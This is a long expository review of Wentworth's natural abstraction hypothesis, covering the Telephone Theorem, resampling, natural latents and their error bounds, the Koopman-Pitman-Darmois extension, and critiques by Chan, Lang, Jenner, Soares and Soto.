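Suppose σ is one millimetre. After 20 rounds there are about a million pieces, and a typical one is off by 4.5 millimetres, but their average is off by only about one millimetre. The averages of rounds 19 and 20 differ by roughly a thousandth of a millimetre. The averages of successive rounds are never exactly equal, but the difference between them shrinks to zero, which is all the theorem requires.

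Branching keeps much more information than an ordinary line of copies. Suppose the original length is uncertain by about 10 millimetres, again following a bell curve. The first pair of copies carries 3.8 bits about it, and the branching process keeps 3.3 bits forever. If the person had made only one copy per round, half a bit would be left after 100 rounds and less than a hundredth of a bit after 10,000.

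Wentworth's general condition for the loophole is that the match between layers improves at each step and becomes perfect in the limit, but the match also has to improve quickly. If one bit flips at step n with probability 0.01/n², about 0.88 bits survive forever, even though every step has some chance of an error. If the probability is 0.01/n instead, each step is still more reliable than the last, but the information tends to zero, though so slowly that about 0.46 bits remain after a million steps. In the string example, the variance of the error that each round adds to the average halves every time, which is easily fast enough. Whether other branching processes keep any information depends on how the number of copies compares with the noise.

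Wentworth suspects that constraints that hold only in the limit always come from averaging many independent errors. The bit with a flip rate of 0.01/n² is a counterexample, since it survives without any averaging. But it needs a copying process that becomes more reliable at every step without extra copies, and it is hard to think of a natural process like that. His guess may still be right for the cases that matter in physics.

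The loophole makes the theorem more useful as an account of everyday concepts, because almost nothing larger than a molecule passes from place to place without any error. The gear's rotation is an average over many jittering atoms, so it is closer to the strings than to the perfectly copied bit.

### The form that abstractions take

If Wentworth is right that most everyday abstractions summarize information that matters at a distance, the theorem implies that those abstractions must be estimates of quantities that stay the same, at least in the limit, from one layer to the next. A gear's rotation speed is a good candidate for a concept because it is the same in every shell of the metal.

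Wentworth was interested in this partly because he wanted a program that could take a detailed simulation of a system and list its natural abstractions. The direct method is to calculate the probabilities of one part of the system given a distant part, but nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general. The full table of probabilities would also be too large to store. For 100 patches of wood in a chair, each with ten possible states, it would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A constraint f(X) = g(Y) requires storing only the two functions, which Wentworth calls "features". Finding them means solving equations, which is hard but much more manageable.

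The only f the proof supplies is the posterior, which for a box of gas is an enormous list of probabilities. Someone still has to discover that three numbers contain the same information.

Wentworth hoped to narrow the form further. Gibbs's distributions belong to a class called exponential families, in which the probability of a microstate depends on a weighted sum of a few features, such as energy. In 2021 he expected natural abstractions in general to have roughly this form, with the conserved quantities as the features. By 2023 he had told Chan and colleagues that his proof of this was wrong, and he thought there was an 80 percent chance that the claim itself was false. This doesn't affect the Telephone Theorem, because its proof doesn't use exponential families.

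In a part of the post that he labelled as still under development, he also suggested that all the natural abstractions in an environment fit together into one set of concepts, and that each observer who relies on natural abstractions uses estimates of some part of that set. One observer might track the gear's speed and another its temperature, but each could in principle share the other's concepts.

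When a reader of the project update asked whether the human choice of mathematics had shaped the result, Wentworth replied that information at a distance is "more a property of the universe than of the observer". He compared it to the conservation of energy. Aliens might do physics very differently, but their predictions would still have to be consistent with this conservation, whether or not they had a word for it. The theorem supports him when the source and the series of layers are fixed and observers start with the same probabilities, because the limiting posterior then doesn't depend on who reads the layers. But someone has to choose the source and the layers, and aliens with other interests might draw the layers elsewhere.

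## The view that redundancy makes a summary natural

The Telephone Theorem only weakly supports step 6, the claim that the surviving information is the same wherever one reads it, because the theorem's summary depends on how someone draws the layers. Leon Lang also objected that the theorem varies the sender of the information (the layer someone reads) but not the receiver (the thing they want to predict). A person looking at nearby objects may want to predict many different distant things, and the theorem doesn't show that they can then discard any of the nearby detail.

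Suppose a news agency sends a different telegram to each of a thousand towns and keeps a file of them all. You need only one town's telegram to predict what people there have read, but you need the whole file to predict what people in every town have read.

Wentworth's later work starts instead from *redundant information*, which is information you could recover from any of many separate parts of a system. The gear's rotation speed is one example. Another is the fact that pencils have a graphite core, which you can learn by breaking almost any pencil and then apply to almost any other, even one on another continent. Physicists use a related idea, that the surroundings of a quantum system carry many copies of the same record, to explain why observers agree about what they see.

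### Redrawing one part at a time

Wentworth's first formal version starts with a system of parts X₁ to X_N and a probability distribution over all of them. A procedure called *resampling* discards the value of one part and draws a new value at random from that part's probabilities given the current values of the others. It then does the same to another part, and keeps going. The redundant information is whatever information about the starting values remains in the parts after a very large number of redraws.

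If the parts are human genomes, a redrawn genome will match the others wherever they all agree. Where a tenth of them carry a mutation, the redrawn genome will carry it about a tenth of the time. Redrawing therefore preserves roughly what human genomes have in common and loses the variations specific to particular people.

If a coin toss has a perfect written record, the result survives forever, because the toss can be restored from the record and the record from the toss. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each redraw of one from the other can add a new error, and the information about the original result soon disappears.

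Having more copies slows this down. Suppose 10,000 people measure a stick, each with a typical error of one millimetre. Redrawing the stick's length from their measurements gives a value about 0.01 millimetres from their average. Redrawing all the measurements from the new length gives an average about 0.01 millimetres from that length. If these two steps are repeated, the average drifts by about 0.14 millimetres in 100 rounds and 14 millimetres in a million. So with finitely many parts, only exact constraints last forever, and Wentworth has to consider systems with infinitely many parts. The answer then depends on whether the number of parts or the number of rounds goes to infinity first, a difficulty he left for a mathematician to resolve.

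Resampling is attractive because its summary should contain every summary the Telephone Theorem could produce. Suppose a quantity passes unchanged through nested layers that don't overlap. Resampling part of one layer can't change the quantity, because the next layer still determines its value and the new sample has to agree with it. This is true however the layers are chosen, so resampling preserves every such quantity.

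Wentworth also argues that nothing else connects distant places. Let F be a record of everything that resampling preserves. Each redraw uses only the neighbours of the redrawn part, so the parts still interact locally once you know F. The Telephone Theorem then applies to whatever F leaves out, so only a quantity that passes unchanged through the layers could still link two distant ones. F already contains all such quantities, so once you know F, the information the first layer carries about the nth falls to zero as n grows.

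This is only a sketch of a proof. Wentworth expected it to contain subtle errors about infinite limits, and he assumed that the redrawing process settles down. He also acknowledged that it does not address how large F is, which matters in the news agency example. Each telegram exists both in the file and in a town, so redrawing either copy restores it from the other, and all thousand telegrams survive. Resampling answers Lang because F serves every receiver, but in this example F does so by keeping every telegram.

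### The smallest variable that makes the parts independent

A different approach looks for the least information needed to explain how the parts of a system are related. A *latent* variable is one that isn't observed directly but is used in a model to explain observations, such as the bias of a coin. If the parts are independent once you know a latent, the latent *mediates* between them. The bias mediates between the tosses, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the next toss from the previous ones.

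Mediators are easy to find, since a list of every part's exact state always works. The useful one would be the smallest, one you could calculate from any other mediator. Wentworth and Lorell informally call this a "minimal latent".

With two parts, X₁ is a mediator, because once you know X₁, X₂ gives you no more information about it. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. You must therefore be able to calculate a minimal latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which means that it is redundant.

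It also shows that a minimal latent need not exist. For the coin toss and the first careless clerk's note, all four combinations can occur, so the only quantity you can calculate with certainty both from the toss alone and from the note alone is a constant. A constant explains none of the 0.53 bits that the toss and note share.

### Natural latents

A natural latent has to meet both requirements. For parts X₁ to Xₙ and a latent Λ, they are:

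- *Mediation*: the parts are independent once you know Λ. The error is the relative entropy between the true joint distribution and the one in which this independence holds exactly. With two parts it equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information they still share once you know Λ.
- *Redundancy*: each part alone determines Λ. The error for part j is H(Λ|Xⱼ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after reading that part.

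Both errors are measured in bits, and both are zero in the exact case. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can determine the temperature from any chunk that contains many molecules, and once you know it, you learn almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant one.

According to the main theorem, if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is another latent that satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines Λ′. In the exact case with two parts, you can calculate Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Λ, the two parts are independent, so the results of the two calculations are independent too. But the results are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Λ′ is therefore constant once Λ is known.

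The approximate version takes three lines. Write ε₀ for the mediation error of Λ, and ε₁ and ε₂ for the redundancy errors of Λ′ on the two parts. The uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once you know Λ splits into what X₁ would remove and what it would not:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁).

The last term is at most ε₁, because X₁ nearly determines Λ′ even without Λ. For the other term,

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂) ≤ ε₀ + ε₂.

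Here X₁ can tell you about Λ′ only by telling you about X₂ or about whatever X₂ leaves open, and both are small. Altogether,

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. By the theorem, you can calculate it from any other mediator, so it is the smallest mediator, and it determines every other redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent. Whether a gas is above 50 °C is redundant across its chunks but contains less information than the temperature, while a full record of the gas between two chunks mediates between them but contains far more. If a system has two natural latents, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

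### When one observer's concept must be a function of another's

The translatability theorem applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same two parts of the world. It assumes that they divide those parts in the same way, give them the same probabilities and each use latents that make the parts independent. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

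One direction is the theorem just proved, since Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the other direction, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so each part alone must determine her latent, which makes it redundant.

The theorem establishes that Bob's latent contains Alice's, but not that Bob has her concept. If he models two chunks of gas by tracking every molecule in the first, he could calculate the temperature but might never do so. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that an agent with limited capacity to pass information between parts of its model should tend to keep only the smallest mediator, and that an agent that can't rely on any single input should tend to track what is redundant. Step 8 of the locality argument needs something like these tendencies, but neither follows from the theorem.

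### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the main theorem with an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (the side that came up more often), and then does the same again. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias has no mediation error. The median is nearly redundant because both batches usually have the same median, and they are likely to disagree only when the bias is close to one half. Averaged over all biases, someone who sees the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The paper's general bound counts this error twice, so the uncertainty about the median given the bias is at most about 0.12 bits. The finer bound above lowers this limit to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly. The actual uncertainty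 is about 0.04 bits.

Neither variable is a good natural latent under the paper's strict definition. The exact bias mediates between the batches, but no finite number of flips can determine all its digits. The median is nearly redundant, but it leaves out much of the information the two batches share, which totals about 3.9 bits by direct calculation. Rounding the bias is a compromise. The next table shows roughly what happens when someone records only which of several equal ranges the bias falls in.

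| Ranges for the bias | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

With coarse ranges, both batches give the same summary, but it explains little of what they share. Finer ranges explain more, but a single batch often isn't enough to identify the right one. A comment on *$500 Bounty Problem* suggests that whether a coin's bias is above one half is a natural latent between two batches of 200 tosses. If all biases are equally likely, this summary leaves about 1.8 of the 2.7 shared bits unexplained, which is the same weakness as in the first row.

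Longer batches make the errors smaller relative to the information the batches share. That information grows with batch length, while both errors stay at around half a bit if the ranges are chosen to match the precision of the data. Such an error would matter much less for macroscopic chunks of gas, which contain enormous numbers of molecules.

Treating each of the 2,000 flips as a separate part would have given a worse result. One flip gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant across the parts. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about 1,000 rolls of a die, and recommend treating them as two batches of 500. The same object can therefore have a good natural latent when divided into large parts but not when divided into small ones.

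### Latents that contain noise

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work used a weaker form of redundancy. A *stochastic natural latent* still mediates, but the parts only have to give the same information about it, so once you have read one part, the other adds almost nothing to what you know about the latent. The definition above is of a *deterministic natural latent*, which each part nearly determines.

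The weaker condition allows a latent to include irrelevant noise. If Alice attaches a random number to the temperature of a gas, the result is still a stochastic natural latent, since neither chunk has any information about the number. But Bob can't calculate her latent, because he doesn't have her random number. Wentworth and Lorell considered their first paper on natural latents mediocre mainly because this problem added an "ugly and confusing caveat" to everything.

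But stochastic latents are easier to test for in data, so they wanted to show that wherever one exists, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. Suppose a mirror fogs and your arms get goose pimples below the same temperature. The exact temperature is then a stochastic natural latent between mirror and skin, because all you can learn about it from either is whether it is above or below that point. If you merge all the temperatures above the point into one value and all those below it into another, you get a yes-or-no variable that you can determine from either the mirror or your skin.

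In the exact case, such merging always works. The possible combinations of X₁ and X₂ fall into separate blocks, the two parts are independent within each block, and the block's label is a deterministic natural latent. The approximate case is harder because a few unlikely combinations can join all the blocks together.

Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025. In August they announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof was supposed to give a deterministic latent with an error at most about nine times that of the stochastic one.

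The proof first replaced the latent with a new one drawn at random using only X₂. This makes one of the redundancy conditions exact, since X₁ adds no information about the new latent beyond what X₂ gives. Next it improved the latent until no error could get smaller without another getting larger. Any two values of the latent that could occur with the same X₂ then implied the same probabilities for X₁, so merging them increased no error. After all such mergers, X₂ determined the latent.

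The first move relied on Wentworth's *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which claimed that drawing the new latent this way increases the other errors by only a limited amount. That result was invalid, and attempts to repair the proof failed. The translatability theorem did not depend on it, because the 2025 paper requires strict redundancy from the start. But without the result, the strict definition may not cover every case that the looser one does.

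*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reports on attempts by Harwood and Jeremy Gillen to fill the gap. One of their simpler results is that any latent you can calculate from X and Y together has redundancy errors of at most H(Y|X) and H(X|Y). These bounds are useful when X and Y nearly determine each other, but two chunks of gas are far from determining each other.

*Redux* gave a new proof on 11 August 2026, almost a year after the first. According to its comments, the AI model Fable helped bring the constant in the bound down to 698. Later versions reduced it to 517 and then 96. The version with 517 came with a proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. That makes a repeat of the 2025 mistake much less likely, provided the formal statement matches the intended one. One commenter was still working to extend the result beyond two parts.

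A constant of 96 is too large for the theorem to be useful in many ordinary cases. If it multiplies the stochastic error, as the nine did in the first attempt, the theorem is informative only when that error is less than about a hundredth of the information the parts share. In Carol's case, the bias has a stochastic error of about half a bit, because a second batch always adds about that much to what the first reveals about the bias. The bound would be about 48 bits, but the batches share only 3.9 bits, and even a latent that never varies has an error of 3.9 bits.

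### Duplicates, numbers and families

Redundancy can make trivial details look important. If two parts of a system are copies of the same book, every misprint is redundant between them, and their natural latent is the entire text. A defender can reply that this is correct for those two parts, since someone who has read one copy knows every misprint in the other. A summary of what many different books share would leave out the misprints and be closer to what we mean by "book". But on this reply, the summary depends on which parts someone compares.

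Numbers raise the opposite problem. The number of apples in a bowl of three can't be inferred from any one apple, and removing an apple changes it, so the number is not redundant across the apples. It is redundant across photographs of the bowl from different sides, or across patches of light leaving the bowl. Using these as the parts lets "three apples" qualify as a natural concept, but it doesn't explain what three apples and three planets have in common. Wentworth expects that the theory will need more than mutual information to handle mathematical concepts such as groups.

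Many systems have no useful natural latent. Two sisters' genomes resemble each other more than two strangers' do, even once you know what people are generally like, so "human" does not make individual people independent. A latent that listed every family would restore the independence, but you could not learn the whole list from any one person's genome. Large random crowds work better as parts than individual people do, because any two crowds have nearly the same averages and range of variation.

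The definition is demanding in the exact case. Wentworth and Lorell prove that an exact natural latent exists only if the parts are independent once you know the value of a deterministic constraint between them, the kind of equation that appeared in the companion to the Telephone Theorem. If every combination of values is possible, the only such constraint is trivial, so the parts must already be independent.

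Allowing approximation doesn't always help either. For the toss and the careless note, using the toss itself as the summary gives a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, and using a constant gives a mediation error of 0.53 bits, which is all the information the toss and the note share.

### Small disagreements about probability

The 2025 theorems hold under small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that both agents assign exactly the same probabilities to the parts. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) showed why this assumption is hard to relax.

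Imagine a channel that carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy of the input, and assigns a probability of only 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, to its being unrelated noise. Bob's probabilities are reversed. The relative entropy between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million.

Under Alice's probabilities, the whole message is a natural latent between input and output. Bob expects input and output to be independent, so under his probabilities a latent containing no information is natural. The errors in both cases are around a billionth of a bit. So two agents whose distributions differ by only 50 bits can have natural latents with very small errors that differ from each other by a million bits.

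Some commenters doubted that this is a flaw. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how a researcher models the entire brain, and a good theory of concepts should allow for that. Alice and Bob also make opposite predictions about nearly every message, so calling their distributions close is odd. A realistic agent might keep two models of the channel, each with its own latent, and assign a probability to each.

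The counterexample rules out the simplest extension of the theorem to agents who almost agree. One repair is to build the latents by redrawing each part from the others. Alice and Bob would still expect very different amounts of information from their latents, but they would agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies for the message. Wentworth later proved a general bound for latents built this way, though it weakens as the number of parts grows.

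Another approach is to look only for latents that don't depend on such bets. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that if a latent over a mixture of several distributions stays natural when the mixture's weights change, it is natural under each distribution separately. The motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker the same property as the redness of a car.

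### Whether redundancy still needs locality

The definition of a natural latent does not involve space, so the two parts can be pencils on different continents or the same system at two different times. For the second case, Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a random process in which one component almost never changes over some period while everything else is thoroughly mixed. The slow component is then a natural latent between the beginning and end of the period.

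Simon's building fits this description. The starting room is a fairly good natural latent between the wandering particle's positions at time 0 and time 3, but by time 50 the particle's position carries too little information about that room. The summary here comes from weak coupling rather than from distance.

Locality still matters because the theorems don't show that natural latents exist. We expect one in a gas because local, chaotic collisions leave distant chunks nearly independent once you know the few quantities that the collisions preserve. If every molecule acted directly on every other, some parts could share a lot of information that the others lack, and a small summary might not capture it.

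Locality also helps with the choice of parts. Physical influence passes between neighbouring regions, and eyes and hands occupy particular places, so compact regions of space are an obvious way to divide the world. But locality doesn't determine how large the regions should be, and the example of the 2,000 coin flips shows that the existence of a good natural latent can depend on their size.

Information that each part reveals on its own is, by definition, the same wherever one reads it. Redundancy turns step 6 into the more exact question of whether this information also accounts for everything that any two parts have in common. In a gas in equilibrium it very nearly does. In the news agency example it does not, because each town shares a telegram with the central file and with no other town. Daniel Filan's house with two antennas is a similar case, since only neighbours on the same side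 receive the same signal.

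## The view that the theorems leave the main claim unproved

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner turned Wentworth's sketch of the Telephone Theorem into a full proof, and they believe that our universe has good small summaries at large distances. But in *Natural Abstractions*, their 2023 review, they warn against treating the theorems as significant evidence for that belief. They think the better evidence comes from intuition and examples.

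Nate Soares, who had hoped for such a theory for years, came to a similar view after questioning Wentworth at length. His model case is a box of gas. Once you know the gas's conserved quantities, more intelligence doesn't improve your long-term predictions until it is enough to simulate every collision exactly. Soares wanted to know when the same is true of windows and trees, and he found the mathematics suggestive only for someone who already shared Wentworth's intuitions.

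### Close to a tautology

Lang's summary of the Telephone Theorem, which he called "uncharitable", has two parts. First, to predict the source from layer n, you need only the probabilities that layer n gives you for the source. This is true by definition, because those probabilities are the prediction. Second, a finite stock of information can't keep shrinking by large amounts, so the probabilities eventually settle. Lang added that tautologies can have interesting structure and that the proof had not been trivial to him.

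Lang suspected that Wentworth wanted a different theorem, with measurable quantities such as pressure, volume or the length of a message in place of the probabilities. He had no idea how to find such quantities in general. Wentworth's notation, f(Mₙ), hides the gap a little because readers can easily picture something like a temperature instead of the full posterior.

The charge seems fair, but a near-tautology can still be useful. The data-processing inequality is hardly more surprising, yet it rules out many schemes for recovering lost information. The Telephone Theorem similarly rules out endless drift, but it doesn't determine what information the distant layers share.

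Two layers may even share information that no observer can use. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run and practically impossible to reverse. If one layer holds a message and the next holds the scrambled version, no information is lost in the mathematical sense, but someone who reads only the second layer can't in practice work out the message. Wentworth agreed that his results did not cover how information is encoded, and said this had become his main topic. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he still lists it as an open problem.

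### Nothing makes the summary small

Suppose the source is a one-gigabyte file and every layer is an exact copy of it. Each layer carries 8 billion bits about the source. Because the copies are identical, the posterior is the same at every layer, and a deterministic constraint links each layer to the next. The Telephone Theorem holds exactly, but the "summary" in this case is the entire file.

Adding noise doesn't fix this. If the file came with a second gigabyte as fragile as the first bit in the telephone message, only that second gigabyte would disappear. The theorem separates information that lasts from information that doesn't, but it doesn't limit how much lasts. The example also has a physical counterpart in starlight, which carries detailed information across light years.

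Wentworth had at one point written that the theorems "basically proved" that far-away information fits into a summary of much lower dimension than the system, while admitting that they had not yet dealt with dimension. Chan and colleagues replied that the dimension was the whole point of the claim. Wentworth conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited". For a while he had thought of deterministic constraints as more or less implying a low-dimensional summary, because the two occur together in so many examples from physics, but he now called that implication "arguably not true in general at all".

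Locality helps limit the size of the summary, because under suitable conditions the information two regions share grows only with the area of the surface between them. But the surface of the ten-centimetre gear has about 3 × 10¹⁷ atoms, and the locality argument needs a summary of just two numbers.

### Infinite chains and ordinary distances

A gear's rotation matters to someone across the room, but noise hides it from anyone in another galaxy, and in the far future of the universe no trace of it will be left anywhere. So if we take the infinite limit literally, the gear's rotation is one of the details that disappear. Chan and colleagues think most interesting concepts are like this, useful over a middle range of distances but not beyond it.

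Soares found the same problem in Wentworth's theorem about repeatedly redrawing the parts of a system. When he gave a counterexample to one version, Wentworth answered that the parts in the sequence must never repeat, so there must be infinitely many of them. Soares then built an infinite system in which the shared information differs from the value that larger and larger finite versions approach. He objected that real systems have finitely many parts ("There are only finitely many windows!"). Physicists often use formulas that break down only at infinity, but this theorem breaks down in the finite cases.

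Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right goal. He defended his informal proofs by saying that he had not yet known how to handle the finite case and saw no point in making the wrong version rigorous. He later said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. The error bounds for natural latents are an improvement because they apply to two finite chunks of a system, but they are useful only once someone has found a latent with small errors.

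Chan and colleagues suggest looking for *plateaus*, ranges of distance over which the information about a source stays nearly constant. The table compares two invented sources whose bits get lost at random as they travel. The first source has 1,000 bits of fine detail that halve every millimetre and 20 bits that halve every kilometre. The second has seven groups of 100 bits, with halving distances of 1 millimetre, 1 centimetre, and so on up to 1 kilometre.

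| Distance | First source (bits left) | Second source (bits left) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,020 | 700 |
| 1 mm | 520 | 643 |
| 1 cm | 21.0 | 543 |
| 10 cm | 20.0 | 443 |
| 1 m | 20.0 | 343 |
| 10 m | 19.9 | 243 |
| 100 m | 18.7 | 143 |
| 1 km | 10.0 | 50 |
| 10 km | 0.02 | 0.1 |

No information about either source survives in the limit, so the Telephone Theorem gives the same result for both. Yet observers 10 centimetres and 10 metres from the first source have practically the same 20 bits, and it would be natural for them to share a concept. Information about the second source falls by about 100 bits with each tenfold increase in distance, with no plateau to mark where detail ends and summary begins.

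Simon's two-room building and the uniform row of cubicles differed in the same way. Whether there is a gap between detail and summary depends on the particular system, so a general theorem can't guarantee one.

Counting alone guarantees only a very weak plateau. If a layer carries B bits and we follow it through k successive stretches of distance, at least one stretch loses at most B/k bits. Suppose the first layer around a gear carries 10²⁰ bits. Over 40 doublings of distance, from a millimetre to about a million kilometres, the guarantee is only that at least one doubling loses at most 2.5 × 10¹⁸ bits.

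Wentworth also described to the reviewers an unpublished variant that needs no chain of layers. It starts with many variables that together carry information about some target, and repeatedly removes the variable whose removal loses the most information. If the target has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, some removal must lose 0.01 bits or less. At that point, removing any single remaining variable would lose little information, so whatever information the remaining variables carry about the target is redundant among them. The hypothesis is that interesting abstractions are found at such points. But the remaining variables may carry no information about the target. If ten variables hold one bit each and the other 990 hold none, the first ten removals eliminate all the information.

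### The hope for a standard form

Wentworth's other route to usable summaries started from a classical result in statistics. R. A. Fisher introduced the sufficient statistic around 1920, and in the 1930s Georges Darmois, Edwin Pitman and Koopman independently found a limit on when a short one exists. Koopman's result appeared in *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic* (1936).

*Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth's post on the theorem, begins with a bell curve of unknown mean and spread. However many samples you draw from it, two numbers, the sample mean and the sample variance, keep everything the samples reveal about the curve. The theorem states that when samples are independent and come from the same distribution, a summary of fixed size exists only for exponential families, in which

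log p(x|θ) = u₁(θ)g₁(x) + … + u_D(θ)g_D(x) + a(x) − b(θ).

Here θ stands for the unknown parameters and the g's are the D features. The log-probabilities of independent samples add, so in an exponential family you can total each feature over all the samples and then discard the samples. For the bell curve, the features are x and x², and their totals give the mean and variance. The harder half of the theorem is that no other kind of distribution allows this.

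The theorem also requires that the range of possible values not depend on the parameters, a condition Wentworth left out, as a comment on *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* points out. For example, if waiting times for a bus are spread evenly between zero and an unknown maximum, the longest wait so far contains all the information in the data about that maximum, yet these distributions are not an exponential family.

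Wentworth extended the theorem from independent samples to large networks in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a few numbers calculated from the whole network keep all its information about the parameters, most of the network's distribution must have the exponential form. A few variables can be exceptions, since a summary of two numbers could record two of the variables. Chan and colleagues wrote out a proof, but some technical conditions remain unsettled.

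To apply this to abstractions, Wentworth wanted to treat a system's starting state as the parameters and its state after endless redrawing as the data. The information that survives redrawing would be the short summary. If that worked, one could describe a chair or a forest by a handful of features and weights, as physicists describe a gas. The plan requires that, given the starting state, the redrawn parts still depend directly only on their neighbours. The proof of this step failed, which led Wentworth to doubt the exponential form.

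The problem may also affect step 6, because the argument that redrawing preserves everything connecting distant places also assumed that the parts still interact locally once you know what survives. According to *Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth said that the first theorem in his post on redundancy has an incorrect proof sketch and might be false.

Soares had a different objection, which would apply even if the proof were repaired. The extended theorem assumes that a short summary of the data exists, and he thought nearly all of its conclusion came from this assumption. The assumption is stronger than assuming that there is little to find out. Suppose a lighthouse stands a known distance off a straight coast and flashes in random directions, and you record where the flashes strike the shore. You want to find one number, the lighthouse's position along the coast, but no short summary of the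 recorded points keeps all the evidence about it. You can safely discard only the order in which they came. Wentworth accepted that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and that he had not paid enough attention to it.

The lighthouse example also suggests that demanding a perfect summary may be a mistake. After many flashes, a best estimate and its margin of error contain nearly all the useful evidence, even though the distribution is not an exponential family. The classical theorem also doesn't restrict data that depend on one another, and *KPD is a weak obstruction* constructs a class of models for such data that have sufficient statistics. So if the exponential form failed, we would lose one way of finding short summaries, but this wouldn't show that they are rare.

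Another gap is that the theorems define all the surviving information at once, without dividing it into separate concepts. For a gear, this information includes speed and temperature, but an observer could just as well track a weighted sum of the two, and changing the weights slightly would give a slightly different concept. Nothing in the theorems as of 2023 singled out speed and temperature. Wentworth has since reported partial progress. In the 2025 update he proposes looking for components of a summary that are natural over different chunks of a system, which might divide the description of an electronic circuit into its wires and transistors.

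### Wentworth's attempts to compute abstractions

Wentworth has said from the start that the hypothesis is mainly empirical. He wanted a program that finds abstractions so that someone could compare its output with the concepts people use. He said three times in 2021 that he expected to run such experiments soon. In his 2022 update he wrote that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms by then, and that this "basically didn't happen".

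Wentworth reported that he and Jeffery Andrade had both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the states of their neighbours. One might expect a good method to pick out the game's gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, but the attempts "basically did not work". He also tried to calculate abstractions of a more local kind inside a neural network that generates images, and said this worked quite well.

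He had not written up either test by the 2023 review, so it is hard to give either much weight. The failure could mean that the theory is wrong about the Game of Life, or only that the calculation was too hard. The success is hard to assess without knowing what would have counted as failure.

The reviewers proposed a test that the theory could visibly fail, using a standard set of handwritten digit images. They suggested training a model of the images, then searching for the smallest function of an image that makes its 784 pixels independent of one another. If the theory is right, that function might record the digit and the handwriting style. One could also redraw an image pixel by pixel, many times, and see whether a six remains a six. The reviewers listed serious problems with the idea, including that the calculations might be intractable and that the writer's intention, which explains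 the pattern, is not part of the image.

Wentworth liked the proposal and said he had run some simple checks on digit-reading networks in 2022. But he said he was trying to get to the right answer quickly rather than to persuade outsiders, and ran experiments only when he would learn something from them. He thought the details he was still unsure of were the ones where it is easy to measure the wrong thing. This is a reasonable way to choose experiments, but it gives other people little evidence.

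His later work, including the 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell, has mostly been theoretical. In the 2025 update, he describes natural latents as perhaps the only rigorous foothold so far and doesn't mention the Game of Life or the image generator. He restates the Telephone Theorem as the claim that information that travels a "nontrivial" distance must be approximately conserved. But at finite distances, the data-processing inequality allows the nearer layers to have carried a million times more information than arrived.

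Wentworth plans to get feedback by checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. Simon's worry about overlooked systems applies here, because the systems that come to mind are usually ones people already understand. One question in the update, for instance, is why people can draw so many systems as boxes joined by lines. One reader answered that we don't try to draw the others. For example, methanol freezes at −98 °C, and a diagram showing why it doesn't freeze at −96 °C would need too many arrows for anyone to follow.

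### Which of steps 4 to 6 are theorems

Step 4, which says that only conserved information survives over many layers, is a theorem about the limit of a fixed chain. Information about a gear's rotation can cross a room while information about the motions of its atoms can't, but that is an empirical fact about steel, air and light.

Step 5 is empirical, as the copied files show, unless one derives it from an added premise such as Simon's weak coupling.

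Step 6 is partly a theorem, because any natural latent that exists satisfies it. Whether gears, forests and cities have good natural latents is an empirical question. The broader claim that redrawing captures everything distant places have in common is mathematical, but it still lacks a valid proof.

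## The view that the summaries depend on the observer

Even if a gas has a small summary, step 8 also requires different observers to arrive at it. Some critics of the locality argument accept much of the physics but reject this step. They think the summary worth having depends on what an observer can sense and wants to know, so agreement between observers mostly shows that the observers are alike.

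### Soto's exchange with Wentworth

In 2024 Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, asked Wentworth whether anyone had written about natural abstractions depending on goals. He suggested that pressure is useful to people because they care about large-scale patterns, and that it would be useless to someone who cared only about the position of one particular molecule.

Wentworth answered that pressure would still be natural for that person. Pressure, volume and temperature summarize nearly all the information in a gas's present state about its state some time later, which includes the molecule's position. He allowed an exception for someone who wants to know only a very fine digit of the position. They can't predict that digit at all, so an empty summary is just as useful to them.

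Soto objected that each value of the pressure is compatible with a huge number of microstates, in which the molecule can be almost anywhere. Grouping the microstates by the molecule's position is unrelated to grouping them by pressure, so knowing the pressure doesn't help anyone find the molecule.

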